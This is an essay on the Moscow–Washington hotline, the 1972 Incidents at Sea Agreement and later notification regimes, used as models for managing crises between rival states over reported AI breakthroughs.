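# Crisis Hotlines and Incident-Prevention Agreements as Models for AI Rivalry

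## Why would news of a rival's AI breakthrough call for a direct line?

A hotline is a dedicated, always-staffed link between two governments or militaries for use in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the best-known one, between Washington and Moscow, in 1963. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave their navies rules for operating close to one another. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up an AI-incident channel, a line for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. All of these arrangements are meant to keep rivals out of a conflict neither wants. How much they could help with AI depends on the kind of crisis AI is likely to cause. One plausible trigger is a reported breakthrough, meaning news, true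 or false, that a rival has made a large and sudden gain in AI capability.

### Why falling behind looks dangerous

In most industries, a company that trails its competitor by six months loses some sales. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have a further reason to worry about falling behind, because their models can do part of the research needed to build better ones.

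Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures from inside one such lab. By May 2026, the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. The company also gives each new model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People still choose most of the problems and judge which results to trust. If AI systems took over this work too, they could design and build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says this has not happened and may never happen, but that it could come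 sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains in *An Alien Mind* that the company steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports both the acceleration and the call to slow down.

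Self-improving research would make a small lead matter more. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another, and AI doubles a lab's research pace once the lab reaches a certain level. In the six months after the leader reaches that level, it does twelve months' work at the old pace while the follower does six, so the lead grows from six months' worth of work to twelve. The follower then reaches the same level and also doubles its pace, and the gap holds steady until the leader reaches the next such level. The numbers are invented, and bottlenecks (chips, electricity, people to review the output) could reduce the effect. But a government that believes even a weak version of this argument will treat a rival's head start as harder to reverse every month.

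Some scholars of international relations think an AI breakthrough could give one state a decisive advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report fears that AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent, for instance by finding an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making a leak-proof missile defence possible. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could thwart such schemes, and that others expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly. These doubts may not matter much for crisis management because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, even unjustified fears of a first strike can make states quick to attack.

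Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), take seriously the possibility that a trailing state would attack, because without a treaty on what the winner may do, the winner's new system could look like a threat to everyone else's existence. Rendall and colleagues are more sceptical that a state would attack now, because superintelligence is still theoretical, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. They make an exception if one side's AI were evidently improving itself quickly.

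Some experimental evidence exists on milder reactions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, those who were ahead chose it less often, and players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe move. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and the preregistered hypothesis about levels of risk was not supported. Volunteers in a stylised game are also very different from a cabinet, though I would still be surprised if governments reacted more calmly than these players did.

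### Why each side sees so little

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they have no comparable way to measure a rival's AI. Training runs are far easier to conceal than silos, as Anthropic notes, and they use general-purpose inputs. The tests researchers use to compare models are imprecise and, according to Rendall and colleagues, often inaccurate.

The public models that outsiders can try have become a poor guide to what a lab has. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to the more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had already described one example, an internal model that appeared stronger than Anthropic's best product and that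 the company did not plan to release. Outsiders occasionally get a glimpse of such models through their results, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mills reports that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would leave rivals with even less evidence of what the labs have.

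The labs also have trouble measuring their own systems. Pachocki writes that as AI overtakes people on more kinds of tasks, it becomes harder to know exactly how capable it is. A government that wanted to answer its rival honestly might therefore be unable to answer precisely.

### The security dilemma and two remedies

Fear and poor visibility produce a security dilemma. One state takes a step to protect itself, its rival cannot tell whether the step is defensive and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. AI fits this pattern closely. The best argument Pachocki sees for quickly training much smarter models is the need for protection against other people's AI. From abroad, a lab building a stronger model for defence looks much like one racing to win.

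The belief that a race is on may be partly mistaken. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI, but Rendall and colleagues find that China does not so far appear determined to race to superintelligence. An American crash programme could give China a reason to join such a race.

One remedy is a restraint agreement, in which rivals promise to slow, limit or pause some AI development as long as the others do too. Support for the idea has grown inside the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. OpenAI has pledged to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Anthropic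 sets demanding conditions for a pause. It wants well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same terms, each able to verify that the others have stopped, and it wants agreement on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Otherwise, a lab that quietly carries on "could inherit the lead".

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification or observation, that lowers mistrust without limiting weapons or capabilities. A state that tells its neighbours about a military exercise in advance, or invites their officers to watch, still holds the exercise. An AI equivalent might be advance notice of a very large training run. The lab would train the same model, but its rival would know about it before the press reported it.

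### False alarms and true alarms

A reported breakthrough can cause panic whether or not the rival has really leapt ahead. If the report is a false alarm, accurate information removes the reason for panic, provided the worried state trusts it. If the rival really is ahead, accurate information confirms the fear, and calming the situation depends on something else, such as what the leading state is willing to promise or share.

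Real cases can mix the two. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a set of reasoning models that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, 2025). A week later investors sold off technology shares. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17% in one day, causing the largest one-day loss of market value of any company on Wall Street up to then. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee put the loss at $593 billion in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* gives a slightly lower figure.

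This alarm was partly justified, because R1 was a strong model and anyone could test it using the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that DeepSeek had published. But press reports focused on a training cost of less than $6 million, which was for an earlier model, V3. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek (2024) calculated the figure of $5.576 million by pricing 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour, and stated that it excluded all earlier research and experiments. The figure was therefore not the full cost of catching up with the American labs, but DeepSeek's published caveat did not prevent the sell-off. Investors worried about chip demand may act differently from a government worried about its security, so the episode is weak evidence about how states would behave. It does suggest that a published correction may do little good unless it reaches the people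 who are about to act.

### Three instruments

A direct line between leaders, such as the 1963 hotline, is for moments when something has gone wrong or seems to have. Each leader can ask what is happening and explain their own side's actions. This is meant to keep either leader from giving an irreversible order based on a wrong guess.

Rules of conduct between operators apply earlier than a hotline does, because they aim to prevent dangerous encounters. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is an incident-prevention agreement, a set of rules and signals that keep rival forces from colliding or misreading each other. Ships' captains and pilots apply these rules themselves, without waiting for their presidents to talk. In AI, the operators might be lab engineers or the military units that run AI agents on computer networks.

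In a joint declaration, two governments state in advance what they will or will not do, as the American and Chinese presidents did on nuclear decisions in 2024. A declaration does not require equipment or inspectors. It is meant to keep each side from assuming the worst about the other on one question, and it gives both a standard they can appeal to later.

### A hypothetical case

States A and B have a restraint agreement on AI. A newspaper reports that a lab in state B has automated AI research. State A has three days to decide whether to abandon the agreement.

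A's government does not know whether the report is true. The report may be baseless. The lab may have reached the halfway stage that Anthropic describes, where AI writes most of the code but people still choose the direction, and a reporter may have called that automation. Or the report may be accurate, and B's lead could already be growing. B's own government may not be sure which is true.

If A leaves the agreement and the report was false, it has destroyed a working agreement for nothing, and B will probably speed up in response. If A stays and the report was true, it holds its own labs back while B pulls away. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to the report, *D* the damage from leaving over a false report, and *L* the damage from staying despite a true one. A government that simply weighs expected damage will leave when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p*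 is greater than *D*/(*D* + *L*). If A thinks that being left behind would be ten times as bad as losing the agreement, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A could therefore leave over a report that it considered probably false. To keep A in the agreement, a message from B would have to bring A's estimate below 9% within three days.

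## What did the Moscow–Washington hotline do in real crises?

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, slow messages used up time that neither side could spare. On 26 October the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long letter with a first offer of a settlement. A messenger brought it to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., according to the telegram reprinted as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), and the embassy dated its translation 7 p.m. The White House received the text at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. Moscow was seven hours ahead, so the letter took about eleven and a half hours to get from the embassy to the White House.

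Before Washington had answered the first letter, a tougher one arrived, demanding that the United States take its missiles out of Turkey. Steven Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* describes Kennedy and his advisers facing two contradictory letters and basing decisions on guesses about what Moscow wanted. Both governments sometimes passed messages through television correspondents because reporters were quicker than diplomats.

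The two governments set up the hotline quickly by the standards of arms control. The United States proposed a direct link on 12 December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, and they signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June. The link opened on 30 August. The White House (1963) announced the agreement as a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation.

FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963) commits each government to keep its end of the link running and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. Neither side promised to send a message, to answer one or to tell the truth. According to the State Department's account in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the American negotiators argued against listing in advance the emergencies that would justify using the link. They wanted to keep it for military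 crises moving too fast for normal consultation, and they left it to the leaders to recognise such a crisis.

### How the link worked

The hotline connected teleprinters, machines that type out text sent over a wire, rather than the red telephones shown in films and campaign advertisements. Its designers chose text because they worried that leaders might misinterpret speech. Text also lets advisers study the exact wording before anyone replies.

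Each leader wrote in his own language, and the receiving side translated. Each end needed machines for both alphabets, so the two governments swapped equipment. The Soviet Union supplied four sets of Russian terminals to Washington, and the United States supplied four sets of English terminals to Moscow, each with a year's spare parts. The recipient always had the sender's original words and could check a doubtful phrase in the translation against them, which became important in June 1967.

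The two sides encrypted their messages with a one-time pad. A teleprinter represents each character as five binary digits. The encoding machine matched these with five random digits from a paper tape and flipped each message digit that was paired with a 1. The recipient used an identical tape to flip the same digits back. If the key on the tape is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused, an eavesdropper learns only the message's length, because for every possible message of that length, an equally likely key would have produced the same encrypted text. The method was also simple enough that neither country had to show the other how its more sensitive cipher systems worked. It required a steady supply of fresh tape, which each country prepared for its own messages and delivered through its embassy.

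The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. A Danish bulldozer operator cut the cable near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

Operators tested the hotline every hour, the Americans in even hours and the Soviets in odd ones, because leaders used it only a few times a decade and it could otherwise break without anyone noticing. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual, and the Soviets sent Chekhov. Staff avoided any text that a nervous reader might take as a hint, including *Winnie the Pooh*, because the bear is a symbol of Russia.

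In 1988, each eight-hour hotline shift at the Pentagon had a non-commissioned officer to look after the equipment and a commissioned officer, fluent in Russian and well briefed on world affairs, to translate. If a message pointed to an imminent disaster, such as an accidental launch, the team was to phone the gist to the White House before finishing the translation.

Later agreements updated the hotline's equipment but kept messages in writing. Satellite circuits came into service in 1978 and fax machines by 1986. According to the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America* (1984), fax was much faster than teletype and could carry maps and charts. Since 2008 the two governments have exchanged formal messages by secure email.

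### Twenty messages in June 1967

Israel and its Arab neighbours went to war on 5 June 1967, with Washington backing Israel and Moscow backing Egypt and Syria. A message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 that morning. It was the hotline's first substantive message, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In his reply, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), Johnson promised to use his influence to end the fighting. The reply left Washington at 8:57 and arrived in Moscow at 8:59.

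The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line* lists the 20 messages the two sides had exchanged by 10 June, nine from Moscow and eleven from Washington, with their times. It also reports that almost four years after the link opened, the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, discovered that its American terminal was in the Pentagon and had it extended to the White House.

The people using the line also caused problems. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, helped Johnson's team interpret the Soviet messages. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records his recollections from November 1968. The American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier, so Johnson's first message went to "Comrade Kosygin", and the Russians wondered whether the president was mocking them.

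A more serious mix-up followed on 6 June. Johnson proposed a cease-fire with a prompt withdrawal, and Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. Moscow had a quick link to Washington but had lost touch with its own delegate at the United Nations, who meanwhile accepted a cease-fire with no withdrawal. These terms were worse for Moscow's allies, and Thompson thought Washington would probably have accepted a cease-fire with withdrawal.

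Supporters of hotlines most often cite the episode of 8 June, when Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. American commanders did not at first know who had attacked. The Sixth Fleet ordered armed aircraft from two carriers to defend the ship. Moscow could have mistaken American warplanes heading towards Egypt for the United States joining the war.

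At 11:17 a.m. Washington time, Johnson sent Kosygin a hotline message saying that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship in error and that American aircraft were on their way only to investigate. He asked Kosygin to tell the proper parties. Kosygin replied at 12:20 p.m. that he had passed the message to President Nasser of Egypt. Thompson called this a very successful use of the line and said it made a big impression on the Russians.

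The other documents from that day, reprinted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, make the success look a little less clear. A State Department official had telephoned the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington with the same explanation at 10:15, an hour before the hotline message went out. Johnson's description of the flight was also incomplete. The fleet commander had authorised the pilots to use force, "including destruction as necessary", to protect the *Liberty*, then ordered all strikes recalled at 10:40, more than half an hour before Johnson told Kosygin that the planes were on their way.

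The message was still truthful on the point that mattered to Moscow, because the United States was staying out of the war. The planes' behaviour soon confirmed what Johnson had said. Washington had just benefited from a similar notice when Israel quickly admitted the attack and apologised. Secretary of State Rusk told the Israeli ambassador that this speed might have avoided very serious consequences.

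### Kosygin's threat

Two days later, on 10 June, Israeli forces were advancing in Syria. At 8:48 a.m. Kosygin warned over the hotline that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones, unless the fighting stopped within hours. He said a clash between the two powers could bring "a grave catastrophe". Johnson had the translation at 9:05. Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure it contained the words "including military".

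With the president's approval, McNamara ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had pointed out that the Soviet submarines shadowing the fleet would report the turn to Moscow at once. The Americans were therefore sending Kosygin a second message, through his own forces. Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* notes Helms's recollection that people in the room spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting.

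Johnson chose a calm tone over the hotline, although some of his advisers worried that politeness would look like backing down. In his reply, sent at 9:39, he said that Israel had promised a cease-fire and believed the firing had stopped. Five minutes later, Kosygin sent an answer saying that he was in constant contact with Damascus and that Johnson's information was wrong. Thompson recalled that the officials around Johnson also suspected the Israelis were still advancing, and Helms was trying to find out through friendly embassies in Damascus.

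The two leaders traded three more messages before noon. According to Thompson, the tension eased after the televised Security Council proceedings showed that Israel had accepted the UN's cease-fire arrangements, and as it became clear that the fighting was ending. Miller adds that Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. The hotline let both leaders argue about the facts within minutes, but settling the argument required evidence from outside the two governments.

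### 1973 and 1979

The State Department's account correctly cites the 1973 Arab–Israeli war as another use of the line but omits how the most dangerous messages travelled. On 23 October, as a UN cease-fire was breaking down, Brezhnev complained of Israeli treachery and asked for joint action in a letter marked as a hotline message (*Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, 1973). It reached Washington at 12:36 p.m., and President Nixon replied at 1:10.

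The gravest message of the war came the next evening. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together and said that Moscow would have to consider acting alone if Nixon refused. The published copy has no hotline marking, and the message probably came through the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The administration responded with a military alert, and Nixon later wrote that words were not making the point.

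Nixon's written answer went by hand to the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m. on 25 October, according to the list of documents in the Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*. Brezhnev's next letter also came through the Soviet ambassador, whose journal records that it pleased Secretary of State Henry Kissinger (Dobrynin, 1973). The two leaders returned to the hotline on the night of 26–27 October. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon promised to take up the question of food and medical supplies for a trapped Egyptian army. The line was not especially fast that night. Kissinger remembered Brezhnev's message starting to arrive shortly after 9 p.m., but the White House Situation Room logged it at 11:35.

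It is unclear why the two governments preferred the ambassador for the sharpest exchange. An ambassador can answer questions and report how the other side reacted, and Kissinger was used to dealing with Dobrynin in private.

In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Moscow first explained the invasion to the US ambassador, claiming that Afghanistan's leaders had asked for the troops. President Carter rejected this in a message to Brezhnev that Alpha History reproduces, calling the invasion a clear threat to peace. UPI (1979) reported that Carter sent a sharp message over the teletype line on Friday 28 December and had Brezhnev's answer early on Saturday. Soviet records match this account. In a minute dated 29 December, the CPSU Politburo (1979), the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved a draft of the reply, which arrived as a personal letter from Brezhnev, and ordered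 it sent over the direct channel.

The Soviet reply rejected Carter's assessment of events, and Carter publicly called it untrue. In his televised address of 4 January 1980, reprinted by Informed Comment (2009), he told Americans that the Soviet claim to have been invited into Afghanistan was false. Soviet forces had killed the Afghan president who had supposedly invited them.

| Date | Message | Route |
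|---|---|---|
| 8 June 1967 | US explanation of the aircraft sent to the *Liberty* | Telephone call to the Soviet embassy, then hotline |
| 10 June 1967 | Kosygin's threat and Johnson's reply | Hotline |
| 23 October 1973 | Brezhnev's protest about the cease-fire | Hotline |
| 24 October 1973 | Brezhnev's threat to act alone | No hotline marking; probably the Soviet ambassador |
| 25 October 1973 | Nixon's answer | Soviet embassy |
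| 25 October 1973 | Brezhnev's next letter | Soviet ambassador |
| 26–27 October 1973 | Exchange about the cease-fire and supplies | Hotline |
| 27 December 1979 | Soviet explanation of the invasion | US ambassador |
| 28–29 December 1979 | Carter's protest and Brezhnev's reply | Hotline |

In 1967 Soviet forces could see what the American planes did, and in 1979 the State Department had counted at least 350 Soviet flights into Afghanistan since Christmas. Both recipients could check the hotline message against their own information, and this affected whether they believed it more than the channel did. A government worried about a rival's AI breakthrough would have much less information to check a message against.

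### From discretion to routine

The 1963 memorandum let each leader decide whether an event warranted a message. On 30 September 1971, the two governments signed the agreement to add satellites and another on nuclear accidents, which for the first time specified events they had to report. Each had to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a nuclear weapon that could raise the risk of war. The agreement also covered military activities that the other side might misread, such as missile launches.

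A duty to notify changes how each side interprets messages and silence. When leaders use a hotline only at their own discretion, a message suggests alarm, while silence could mean almost anything. If both sides have agreed to report a certain kind of event, reporting one is ordinary compliance and failing to report it is a breach.

Governments still had to judge whether an event belonged on the list. *Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022) mentions a dispute over whether American officials should have used the hotline in 1980, after a missile exploded at a US Air Force site near Damascus, Arkansas. It also describes a Soviet false alarm in September 1983, when the warning system reported incoming American missiles and the military did not use the hotline to ask whether the launch was real.

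The hotline might have been too slow for that anyway. On 10 June 1967 Kosygin's message took 17 minutes to reach Johnson, and Johnson's answer left Washington 34 minutes after that. A missile fired from the United States would reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour.

In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to handle notices that do not need a leader's attention. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. The staff first exchanged notifications under agreements that included the 1971 accord and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and their work later grew to cover more than 16 treaties and agreements. Leaders may go years without using the hotline, but the Centers' officials send and receive notices routinely, so they have practice and know what normal traffic looks like.

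People often confuse the hotline with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. When President Obama repeated a warning to Moscow on 31 October 2016 against interfering in the US election, the message went through the Centers, though some accounts say he used the hotline. It was sent on a channel for cyber incidents that the United States and Russia had set up in 2013 and ran over the Centers' link. Miller lists this channel separately from the leaders' hotline, and American officials identified it when they confirmed the warning in November 2016.

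### Miller's case for hotlines, and the objections

Miller, a security scholar at Harvard's Belfer Center, sees three uses for a hotline. Leaders can explain a suspicious event before the other side reacts to it. If a war starts, they can agree on limits, which the strategist Thomas Schelling thought enemies would struggle to do without explicit communication. They can also negotiate an end to a war that neither intended. A dedicated line is useful because in an emergency governments may have no time to arrange other channels, and ordinary networks may be down. Miller also considers the hotline a confidence-building measure, because setting one up shows that both sides take the danger of unwanted war seriously. He thinks it is worth having as insurance, given how little it costs.

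Only the first of these uses has a track record. The superpowers never had to limit or end a war with each other, and the hotline might not have survived one. Miller cites the strategic analyst Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the link could not have lasted long enough to keep the capitals connected through a nuclear exchange.

Miller also describes misuse of the hotline. He judges that Kosygin's threat intensified the 1967 crisis. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, Kissinger and his aide Alexander Haig drafted a hotline message to Moscow that was meant, Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, "to keep up the pressure". Simon and Simon's study of the 1967 messages, as reported by Taylor and Bean, found that Soviet officials used them to pass on important information and sometimes to calm the situation, but also to hide their intentions, gain time and assign blame. When the recipient has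 no way to check a reassurance, a government that wants to mislead can send one as easily as an honest government can.

This objection is serious, but it applies to every channel. Brezhnev's threat in 1973 apparently reached Washington without the hotline, and Moscow gave its false account of Afghanistan to an ambassador before repeating it over the line. The hotline adds speed, which has its own drawbacks. Miller notes that haste can be dangerous in itself, that some disputes end more easily when a vague message lets one side retreat without humiliation, and that a direct exchange between leaders can leave out officials who know more. A hotline can also go unused. Neither side sent a message during the weeks of rising tension before the 1967 war, and American officials have had trouble getting their Chinese counterparts to use the US–China hotline.

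Historians cannot observe how the same crises would have gone without the hotline. Leaders turn to it in the worst crises, so the tension of those crises is not evidence against it. Their peaceful endings are only weak evidence for it, because the superpowers also avoided fighting each other in crises where it played little part. Thompson's praise for the *Liberty* message is valuable because he was close to the exchange, but he also belonged to the team that sent it. Without the line, the Soviet embassy would still have relayed the 10:15 telephone call to Moscow, probably some hours later, and the planes would still have turned back.

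## How did the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement reduce dangerous encounters?

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other at sea, causing many of the alarms that might have led leaders to use the hotline.

### Collisions before the agreement

Until about 1960 most of the violence took place in the air, because American planes flew along the Soviet border, and for a time across it, to gather intelligence. The naval historian David Winkler, quoted in Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), estimates that air duels killed more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators between 1945 and 1960. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites a higher estimate of over 200 deaths among American airmen alone. Satellites later took over part of the intelligence gathering. Meanwhile the Soviet navy, which had mostly kept to its own coasts, began sending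 warships and intelligence ships to follow American fleets.

On 9 May 1967 the Soviet destroyer *Besslednyi* met an American anti-submarine group in the Sea of Japan and began probing the screen of ships around its aircraft carrier, the USS *Hornet*. The next morning the destroyer USS *Walker* moved between the *Besslednyi* and the carrier, a manoeuvre sailors call shouldering. Over the next two hours one observer counted fourteen approaches within 100 yards, two within fifty feet, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016). Then the ships collided and scraped along each other for about a minute.

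A second Soviet destroyer and the *Walker* collided a day later, leaving a small hole above the waterline in each ship. Within two minutes, the Soviet ship signalled that the *Walker* had broken the international rules for preventing collisions. The American captain thought this was too quick for anyone to have written the message after the impact. He signalled back that the Soviet ship was at fault.

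Neither collision appears to have injured anyone, but the political reaction was fierce. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested giving captains specific guidance on how to protect their ships, including with weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, replied in the newspaper *Izvestiya* that it was easy to imagine the result if warships began shooting whenever they collided. An Associated Press analysis published with The Michigan Daily's *Soviet, U.S. Ships In New Collision* (1967) described relations as already strained by the Vietnam War. Both governments complained through diplomats rather than over the hotline.

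Other encounters killed people. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) recounts that on 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS *Essex* and crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its whole crew. On 9 November 1970 a Soviet destroyer cut in front of the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the eastern Mediterranean. The carrier hit it and knocked seven sailors overboard, two of whom died.

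The United States had proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted the day after the *Ark Royal* collision. One day is very little time to change a government's policy, so the Soviets may already have been planning to accept. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main motive on both sides. Soviet exercises now put large numbers of American and Soviet ships close together, and one collision could have drawn in others nearby. During the talks, a Soviet interpreter confided another worry, that some young Soviet captains lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill to operate near the Americans far from home.

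### The text of 1972

Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Gorshkov and the American navy secretary, John Warner, signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit with Brezhnev.

The agreement has ten short articles. Article I limits it to warships, naval support ships and crewed military aircraft. Article II requires both sides to make their captains follow the letter and spirit of the international collision rules. Those rules assume that ships want to keep apart, so a captain who wanted to be a nuisance could exploit them, for instance by approaching a carrier from the side on which it had to give way.

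Article III adds rules for warships that are close together on purpose. They must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder the manoeuvres of a formation. Ships may still spy on each other, but a ship that follows another to watch it must keep a distance that "avoids the risk of collision" (Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*) and must not hinder or endanger it. The article also protects ships that are launching aircraft or refuelling at sea, because they have to hold a steady course and cannot easily dodge, and it bars formations from manoeuvring in busy shipping lanes.

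Article III also bans simulated attacks. Captains may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights on their bridges. A crew with guns aimed at it cannot tell a drill from an attack, and its captain may fire rather than wait to find out. Article IV extends the ban to aircraft and also forbids their commanders to perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.

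Several provisions cover how the navies announce their intentions. Under Article V, ships in sight of each other signal before launching or landing aircraft, and aircraft show their lights at night when they can. Article VI encourages wider use of the International Code of Signals, a set of flag and light codes that any ship can look up, and allows the navies to try out new signals. For example, IR1 came to mean that a ship was doing oceanographic work, and an American officer could read it without knowing Russian. The same article requires radio warnings, as a rule three to five days ahead, of any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft.

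Under Article VII, the navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through naval attachés posted in each other's capitals. Under Article VIII, the agreement renews every three years unless one side withdraws. Article IX sets up the yearly review, and Article X creates a committee to consider, among other things, whether ships and aircraft should keep fixed distances from each other.

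The committee's first meeting led to a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. This mattered to Moscow because its merchant fleet had grown quickly and its navy could not protect it everywhere.

### What the incident counts can prove

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success for arms control in a 1985 article in *International Security*. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, writes that two years after it took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40. He takes these numbers from a 2009 article by a retired admiral, Eric McVadon, and does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. The agreement itself may have changed the count, because from 1972 officers could judge an encounter against a written list of forbidden acts.

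Winkler's history of the encounters covers more cases, about 250 according to *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of the book, but a list of known cases does not give a reliable yearly rate. Official records are also incomplete. In its 2022 *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information*, the U.S. Navy reminded commanders that they had to report Russian breaches within 15 days, because under-reporting was weakening the American position at the annual review. Commanders in the 1970s may have under-reported incidents too.

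Even if incidents did fall, the agreement may not have caused all of the decline. Redden and Saunders note that incidents also dropped from late 1968 through 1969, before any talks, partly because of American complaints, and then rose again in 1970. The navies therefore negotiated soon after a bad year, when some improvement was likely anyway. Relations between the superpowers were also improving in the early 1970s, and Soviet captains were gaining experience on the open ocean.

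The thaw in US–Soviet relations cannot fully explain the drop in incidents. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them, even though Washington put its forces on alert. The drop also outlasted the thaw. According to FAS, President Reagan's navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

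Lehman gave specific examples, which are better evidence than the totals because they link a complaint to a change in behaviour. In 1983 he said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the yearly meeting, "those practices stopped". The Soviets also objected to the way American fighters joined up with their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman was defending his own navy's arrangement, but he served in an administration with little interest in flattering Moscow.

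### Why it survived the end of détente

The agreement's hardest test in its first decade came in spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States had sent the USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times between 11 and 18 April. After two more incidents, the head of the American navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked his superiors out of it. Cifrino argued that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation. The review was also the place to complain about such behaviour.

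The delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment. Its hosts were offended, and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Because naval officers ran the agreement, they could keep working together while their governments denounced each other. The Soviet navy also wanted to protect the agreement because no other branch of the Soviet military dealt as regularly with an American counterpart, and this gave it prestige at home.

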